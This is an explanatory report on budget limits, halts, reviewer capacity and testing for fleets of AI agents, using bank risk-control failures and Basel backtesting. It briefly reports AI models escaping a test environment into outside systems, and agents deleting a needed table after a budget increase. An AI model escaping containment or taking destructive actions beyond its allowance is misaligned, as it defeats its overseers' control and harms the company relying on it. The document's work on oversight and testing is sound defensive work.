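|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 70% ($175,000) | Every order within its allowance | Any action the owner always wants a person to decide | Nothing further |
| 70% to 90% ($225,000) | Orders with a charge of $5,000 or less | Orders with a higher charge | Increases in any group's allowance; new agents with power to spend |
| 90% to 100% ($250,000) | Listed essentials, up to $10,000 | All other orders, up to $15,000 | Orders that do not fit either amount |
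| 100% or more | Reading, drafting, cancelling orders, and jobs that already have a reservation | Selling goods or ending contracts to reduce exposure | Every new charge |

Reading, drafting and cancelling continue at every level, because they add nothing to the company's exposure and cancelling can reduce it.

Suppose all fifty agents try to sign a machine contract within the same minute, and each contract carries a $14,000 charge. If none of the budget has been used, the first twelve contracts go through and use $168,000. The thirteenth would take the total to $182,000, so it and the other 37 wait for a person. If a false price alert caused the rush, the company has twelve bad contracts instead of seventeen. An email warning at 70% would not have prevented the extra five, because the agents could have signed them before anyone opened it.

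The speed at which the budget fills up is also informative. The time left is

headroom ÷ charges per hour

At 70%, the fleet has $75,000 of headroom. That will last 30 hours if charges run at $2,500 an hour, but only three hours at $25,000 an hour. The owner could have the software treat less than four hours of headroom as if the fleet had reached 90%. This would sometimes interrupt legitimate work on a busy morning.

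The fleet can also pass 100% without placing an order, because charges on refundable machines rise when the refund period ends. If six unconfirmed machines take the total from $175,000 to $253,000, blocking new orders does not bring it down. Someone has to inspect the machines and accept the ones the company needs. Each acceptance removes $14,000, so one brings the total to $239,000 and two bring it to $225,000. Credit Suisse's auditors found that breaches of this kind stayed open about twice as long as those caused by trading or changes in collateral, so they need a deadline as well. Warning staff several days before each refund period ends would be better still.

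### How many reviewers the steps need

Holding an order for human approval is safe only if the reviewer has time to examine it. If agents send 200 approval requests an hour and each takes three minutes to review, ten people would have to work without a break to keep up.

Even ten reviewers would fall behind, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. When several arrive at once, a queue forms, and reviewers with no spare time never clear it. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (requests arrive at random and some take longer than others), eleven reviewers would keep the average wait to about two minutes, and twelve to about 40 seconds. Covering meal breaks and night shifts would require many more reviewers.

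If the company has only three reviewers, they can handle 60 requests an hour, and 1,120 requests will be waiting after eight hours. To keep up, they would have to spend only 54 seconds on each request, which would make them more likely to approve whatever looks normal. At Credit Suisse, the in-business risk analyst who covered Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients, compared with 15 to 20 in an earlier job at the bank.

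Three minutes may be enough for an order for steel, but it is too short for most code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of research on coding agents, reports, citing Google, that developers there spend about 60 minutes on average getting each of their code changes through review. It also cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autonomous agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Review is probably one reason for the gap, along with testing and limited demand for more releases.

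Review should match the risk. Bhati argues that having a person read everything would limit agents' output to what people can read, and that having one model approve another's work leaves little independent evidence. For the purchasing company, software could check the price, supplier and refund terms of every order and send a person only those that fail a check or carry a large charge. If that left 30 requests an hour, reviewing them would take 90 minutes of work, which two people could manage.

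The system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. At Credit Suisse, the breach continued while people waited for a reply from Archegos or from one another. An agent's request should lapse after a set time, and the ledger should then release the budget reserved for it. This delays some good orders but prevents unanswered requests from being treated as approved.

### The harm done by stopping

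Stopping an agent can itself cause a loss, especially in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent signs a contract for a $20,000 machine, but the risk budget runs out before the agent can book transport and an installer. The machine then sits in the supplier's warehouse, where storage costs $200 a day. A coding agent stopped halfway through moving customer records could leave some in the old database and some in the new one.

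The ledger can prevent much of this by reserving enough for the whole job at the start. If transport and installation carry charges of $1,500 each, the agent reserves $17,000 instead of $14,000 and can finish even if other agents use up the rest of the budget. However, fifteen such jobs would set aside $45,000 for later steps, and other agents could not use that money in the meantime. For jobs too long to reserve in full, the designer can mark points where it is safe to stop and reserve enough to reach the next one.

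Finishing the job is the wrong choice if someone has taken control of the agent, so the owner needs both a pause and a halt. During a pause, agents finish jobs that have reservations but start no new ones. This suits a budget that has filled up. During a halt, the software cancels every permit at once, despite the damage from unfinished work. A halt is appropriate when the bank statement shows payments missing from the ledger, or when an agent has used a login that nobody gave it.

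Some work should continue even after a limit is reached, and the $10,000 for essentials is meant for that work. A factory might lose $20,000 a day because it lacks a $500 pump seal, far more than it could lose by buying the seal by mistake. The list of essentials needs to be short and name specific products, suppliers and quantities. If it just had an entry for "urgent repairs", an agent could describe almost anything as urgent, and managers would be tempted to add their own projects.

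### Using up a budget to halt a fleet

A limit that stops the fleet also gives an attacker a way to stop it. An attacker could set up a fake supplier that offers cheap machines, wait for agents to send signed contracts and never reply. Because it is unclear whether the company owes the money, the cautious rule for unclear outcomes keeps each contract on the ledger at the full $14,000. Twelve contracts bring the total to $168,000. The attacker could then offer refundable goods with a $1,000 charge, and 57 of those orders would bring the total to $225,000. The company may lose no money to the fake supplier, but at that total its agents can place only essential orders and exceptions.

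Releasing unclear charges sooner would make overspending more likely, so a sub-limit is a better defence. If orders from suppliers that have never delivered anything can use at most $40,000 of the budget, the fake supplier ties up two contracts and a dozen small orders, and the agents can keep buying from everyone else. Genuine new suppliers would share the same $40,000, so some would have to wait until a person had checked them. The attacker might also get round the sub-limit by taking over an established supplier's email account.

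An attacker could also target the reviewers. Two hundred fake requests an hour would make the real ones hard to find, and a tired reviewer might approve a harmful order among them. The company can limit how many requests from one source may wait at a time and group similar ones so that a person can reject them together. It should also find out why a budget has filled up before releasing more. Otherwise, an attacker could fill the budget, get managers to raise the total, and then steal the extra.

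### Running without agents

Some US banks are preparing in case they have to switch agents off. In November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized banks had set up teams to examine their systems after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Four people familiar with the matter said banks were restricting what their own agents could reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. One of the four said banks were also limiting how long agents could keep working, storing passwords and records where agents could not reach them, and making backup plans to keep operations running if they had to shut an agent down.

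The details about working time and backup plans come from one unnamed person, and Reuters does not report what the plans contain. A limit on working time makes sense for an agent that slowly drifts off its task. It would do little about a burst of activity that uses up a budget in a minute, and like any other stop, it can leave jobs half-finished.

The purchasing company's backup plan would have to start with human buyers. If the fleet places 400 orders a week, 60 of them essential, and a trained buyer can place 30, two buyers could place the essential orders while the other 340 wait. They would need their own logins, suppliers' phone numbers and a recent list of open orders, all stored where the agents' failure could not affect them. The company also has to keep those buyers on staff. If it has dismissed everyone who knew how to order steel, managers will be under pressure to let the agents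 continue, as Credit Suisse's managers were with a large client.

After a halt, a named person should approve the restart once someone has found the cause. A budget that refills automatically on Monday morning would let the agents resume whatever used it up the week before. The fix may be a new prompt or a different model, which can make the old risk charges wrong. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and risk managers, says a company should reassess its controls whenever it changes a model, tool connection or prompt, or broadens an agent's mandate, with more effort for riskier changes. The company could first restart five of its fifty agents, with a combined allowance of $25,000, and compare their orders with suppliers' records for a few days before restarting the rest.

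## Testing whether a budget system works

Whoever approves a budget system has to judge it before it has had much chance to fail. Bank supervisors make a similar judgement about risk models by backtesting them, which means counting the days on which a bank lost more than its model forecast. Backtesting works for losses expected a few times a year, but it gives an approver almost no information about harm expected once in 10,000 actions.

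### Counting the days that VaR missed

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its one-day VaR at the 99% level with its results for each of the last 250 trading days. It uses both its actual result and the result it would have had if it had held the previous evening's positions all day. A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds the VaR. The bank counts exceptions separately for the two kinds of result and takes the higher count. A day with missing data is also an exception, so a bank cannot lower its count by losing the records of a bad day.

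An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the daily chance of an exception, 1% for an accurate model. The committee sorts the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions is green and has no consequences. From five to nine is amber, and the multiplier that helps set the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.92. Ten or more is red. The multiplier then rises to 2, and the supervisor may ban the model.

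The table comes from binomial probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Days the model really covers | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests that the model covers only 98% of days. But an accurate model has five or more exceptions in about one year out of nine, so five is a reason to investigate. Ten is close to proof that the model is faulty. The test also misses many poor models. A model that covers 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still falls in the green zone 44% of the time.

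A higher threshold rejects fewer accurate models but accepts more inaccurate ones, and a lower threshold does the reverse. If supervisors rejected models at seven exceptions, they would reject 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of those with 97% coverage instead of 99%. That gap matters because, if results are normally distributed, the weaker model's VaR is about a fifth too low. The committee found no single threshold that kept both errors low, so it uses an amber zone.

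Anyone reading the count of exceptions also has to consider what caused them. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, an earlier version of the rules, lists several possible causes, from bad luck to an overseas office that reports its positions wrongly. It also says that a sudden change in markets could by itself give an accurate model ten exceptions, but that supervisors should accept this explanation only in extraordinary circumstances. A low count is not evidence that a bank's records are free of fraud. If false trades like Kerviel's enter both the VaR and the daily result, the two can agree while the real position grows.

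The purchasing company can backtest its charges in the same way. If each charge is meant to cover the loss on 99 orders out of 100, the company can apply the table to 250 finished orders and reject the formula if ten or more lost more than their charges. An order counts as finished only after the refund period has ended and someone has checked the loss against outside receipts. The Basel Committee forbids banks from assigning traders to several desks just to improve backtest results, and the company needs a similar rule against moving agents between groups for that purpose.

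### Harm too rare to count

Suppose the company wants no more than 1 order in 10,000 to go to a fraudulent supplier. A system that just meets this standard would get through 250 orders without a fraud 97.5% of the time. A system with ten times that fraud rate would do so 78% of the time, so a clean record of 250 orders does little to distinguish the two.

The number of clean trials the company needs follows from one equation. If each trial has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

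p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of AI models.

| Highest rate to support | Clean trials needed |
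|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

At 400 orders a week, 29,956 orders would take about 75 weeks. If one fraud occurred during the test, the company would need about 47,400 orders in total to support the same rate. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would have a 26% chance of failing the 29,956-order test because of at least one fraud. The required rate of 1 in 10,000 is also not very strict for this company, which would still expect about two frauds a year.

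Testers can run fewer trials if they make failures more common. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) does this for language models with a method called importance sampling. Testers sample from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each failure by the original model's probability of producing that run, divided by the altered model's. If 200 of 1,000 altered runs fail and each failing run has a weight of 1/2,000, the estimated failure rate is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model seldom fails in a way that the original does. Testers also need the original model's output probabilities, which a company that rents its model may not be able to get.

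### Thirty thousand orders that are not 30,000 trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials. When orders come in related groups, Kaur counts each group as fewer trials, using the same formula that gives the effective number of independent models. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the number of trials falls by a factor of 3.4, so the company's 30,000 clean orders count as about 8,800. The upper bound then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900. Kaur calls this a rough approximation, but related trials always make a clean record weaker evidence.

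The correlation may be close to 1 when orders share a common trigger. If the 30,000 orders came from 60 price alerts, and all the orders placed after an alert go right or wrong together, the company has only 60 trials and can conclude that at most 5% of alerts lead to disaster. A trigger that never occurred during the test has not been tested. In the mixed fleet of 100 agents described earlier, the trigger had a 0.1% chance of occurring each week. The company would need about 3,000 weeks without a disaster, or 58 years, to support a rate that low.

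With enough attempts, an agent can also complete a task that it failed every time in testing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where testers start the agent ten times at each step and it fails every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is no more than 1% over at least 169 attempts. If it keeps the steps it has passed, the same limit holds for only ten attempts. For example, an agent that gets a fake supplier approved and then fails to pay it has kept its progress, because the supplier is still on the approved list.

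Even those figures assume that no hidden cause links the steps. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent passes each in 10% of tests. It completes both at the first attempt 1% of the time if the steps are independent, but 10% of the time if both depend entirely on one hidden condition, such as a stolen password.

Test orders also have to resemble real ones. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a test set were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks.

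A budget system may also fail in a way that testing has not yet revealed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the chance that the next test fails in a new way, updated after every test. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If three kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 test orders, the chance that the next order fails in a new way is about 0.3%. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in the test.

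### Planted breaches

Waiting for accidents is a slow way to compare systems. Kaur considers a test that exposes a fault in 90% of bad systems and gives a false alarm for 10% of good ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from a good system as from a bad one. If bad systems fail once in 1,000 trials and good ones once in 2,000, about 4,400 trials without a failure would provide the same evidence.

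Someone has to run a test on systems with known faults to know that it catches 90% of bad systems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials that report no harm, where it matters how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For a fleet of agents, the simplest check is a planted breach, a harmless violation that a tester creates to see whether anyone notices. The tester might move $1 between two company accounts without a ledger entry, or falsely record that an order was cancelled, after the supplier has agreed to help.

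The tester records how many planted breaches staff and software find, and how long each detection takes. If they find all 20, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 0.05^(1/20), or 86%, so they could be missing one in seven. Finding all 60 raises the bound to 95%. The company can use the slowest detection time to estimate how much a real breach could cost. If agents could spend $25,000 an hour outside the ledger and one planted breach went unnoticed for six hours, the company should assume it could lose $150,000 before anyone reacted.

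Some planted entries should come with a believable excuse, because staff at several banks saw false trades and accepted the trader's explanation. A breach counts as found only when someone has checked it against an outside record. A person outside the team should keep a sealed list of the planted entries, so that a thief can't pass off their own fraudulent entry as part of the test.

Passing this test shows that the company detects breaches like these at about the measured rate and speed, but not whether it would detect breaches that use methods the testers did not think of.

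### Simultaneous requests and replayed incidents

The ledger is the easiest part to test. If $40,000 of headroom remains and fifty requests for $14,000 each arrive at once, the ledger should approve exactly two. To test fault handling, testers can send confirmations twice and shut the ledger down halfway through a reservation, then add up the balances of the agents, the groups and the company to see whether they agree.

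A ledger that handles only 300 reservations a second can get through 30,000 trials in under two minutes. The testers must vary the timing, because repeating one harmless sequence 30,000 times is closer to running a single trial. They should also run the test on a copy of the ledger with its lock switched off, to confirm that the test catches the overspending. One unexplained overspend is enough to reject the ledger. A pass shows that the ledger keeps charges within the budget under the timings tried, but the charges may still be wrong and agents may still be able to bypass the ledger.

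The company can test the charges by feeding recorded requests from past incidents into the new system and comparing its charges with what the company eventually lost. Mohammadi recommends calibrating charges this way and then checking them against receipts. The company should hold back some incidents until the formula is final. Otherwise, the designers can adjust it until it handles every incident they know about.

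Passing this test proves that the system would have stopped the recorded requests. Live agents might still have got past it by reacting to the refusals, which a recording can't do. The company can partly test for this by putting live agents in the same situation in a sandbox.

### Stopping drills

In a stopping drill, someone halts the fleet on an ordinary working day without warning the staff. Observers note when the last action left the company, which jobs were left unfinished and whether the human buyers could place the essential orders. At $25,000 an hour, a halt that takes three minutes lets through another $1,250. One drill should take place at night, and another while a machine that holds an advance from the ledger is offline. The company loses some work in each drill, so the first few should take place in a quiet week.

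The people who grant exceptions should be tested too. A tester could ask a manager to approve an over-limit order for an important customer, with a deadline an hour away, and see whether the manager follows the rules. The order should go to a cooperating supplier so that a mistaken approval does no harm.

Passing a drill shows only that the fleet stopped, or that the manager refused, under that day's conditions. The managers at Credit Suisse were under more pressure than a drill can create, because a real client might have left. The stopping drill also doesn't show that the halt would work against an agent that has obtained someone's password, unless the testers include that case.

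### Review by people outside the team

Designers tend to test for the failures they designed against, so people from outside the team should review the system. These reviewers should have the design, the records and real access, and their main task should be to spend money without the ledger recording it. A pass shows only that the reviewers found no way to do this in the time they had, so the approver should ask how long they worked, what they could access and whether the team could edit their report.

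Banks have long had their models independently reviewed, but current US guidance offers little help with agents. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards. According to a summary by the consultancy Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance does not apply to generative or agentic AI.

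A review also goes out of date. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that traditional model reviews largely assume a model's behavior stays the same between reviews. An agent may behave differently right after a model update, so the company should repeat the cheap tests after each update.

Nagaraj and Lee propose a check that outside reviewers could make on the fleet's risk estimate. They calculate the risk agent by agent, then try to predict it from a few features of the whole fleet, such as how many agents share a model and how much they do without approval. In simulated data, the prediction explained 95% of the variation when the features included everything that mattered, and 53% when one cause was missing. A large gap between the predicted and calculated risk is a sign that reviewers have overlooked something, but it doesn't show whether that is a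 hidden common trigger or agents reacting to one another.

### Six designs against six failures

Kaur recommends that testers write down what would count as failure before they begin. An approver can use the table, which covers each design separately, to help decide what to put on that list. For example, priced allowances charge each action's estimated loss to one agent's allowance and keep no shared total, and monitoring alone does not block any actions.

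A dagger (†) marks the 19 of 36 judgements that rest on reasoning alone. The other 17 draw on a simulation, an experiment or a real case, but the bank cases are evidence about agents only by analogy.

No design withstands wrong prices, false records or waived breaches on its own. An approver should therefore reject any proposal that has only a ledger, even if it does well in the simultaneous-request test, until it adds outside receipts and a rule about who may raise the total. Fixed shares withstand the other three failures, but they would stop the purchasing agents from buying a $20,000 machine.

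| Design | Common trigger | Split actions | Wrong prices | False records | Late data | Waived breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual caps** | Fails: fifty agents lost 2.4 times the tolerance | Fails: $1.5 million got through in small orders | Partly: face value needs no estimate, but it ignores what the company can recover† | Fails: false offsets kept Kerviel's desk under its cap | Holds: each check needs only the order itself† | Fails: Archegos stayed over its limits for months |
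| **Fixed shares** | Holds: the shares never add up to more than the total† | Holds: small orders use up a share as fast as one large order† | Fails: every share lets through too much† | Partly: a false cancellation frees only one agent's share† | Holds: no check waits for news of losses† | Fails: a manager can raise one share without cutting another† |
| **Shared ledger** | Partly: no overspending in 300 runs, but 59% of runs overspent when recovery fell too | Holds: splitting an order did not reduce its charge | Fails: charges at half the right level led to overspending in 32% of runs | Fails: false refund labels led to overspending in 77% of runs | Partly: it blocks orders before losses appear, but late price corrections did not help | Partly: it records exceptions, but a manager can raise the total† |
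| **Priced allowances** | Fails: allowances can add up to more than the total† | Fails: ten $50 coupons used none of Chen's budget | Fails: an agent can repeat an action whose charge is too low† | Partly: software sets the price, but it may trust a false cancellation† | Fails: a $1,000 charge stays too low if nobody records that the refund period has ended† | Fails: two models deleted a needed table in every run after Chen raised the budget |
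| **Circuit breaker** | Partly: losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance even with instant data | Partly: it adds up small losses, but only after they happen† | Partly: it responds to actual losses, whatever the charges were† | Fails: hidden losses never reach the threshold† | Fails: losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance | Fails: a manager can restart the fleet without finding the cause† |
| **Monitoring alone** | Fails: Knight lost over $460 million while relying on staff to watch a screen | Partly: a count by supplier can reveal the pattern after payment† | Partly: receipts reveal low charges after the loss† | Partly: outside records exposed several traders, but often after many months | Fails: Anthropic found a false police tip after 72 days | Fails: JPMorgan's reports showed more than 330 breaches |
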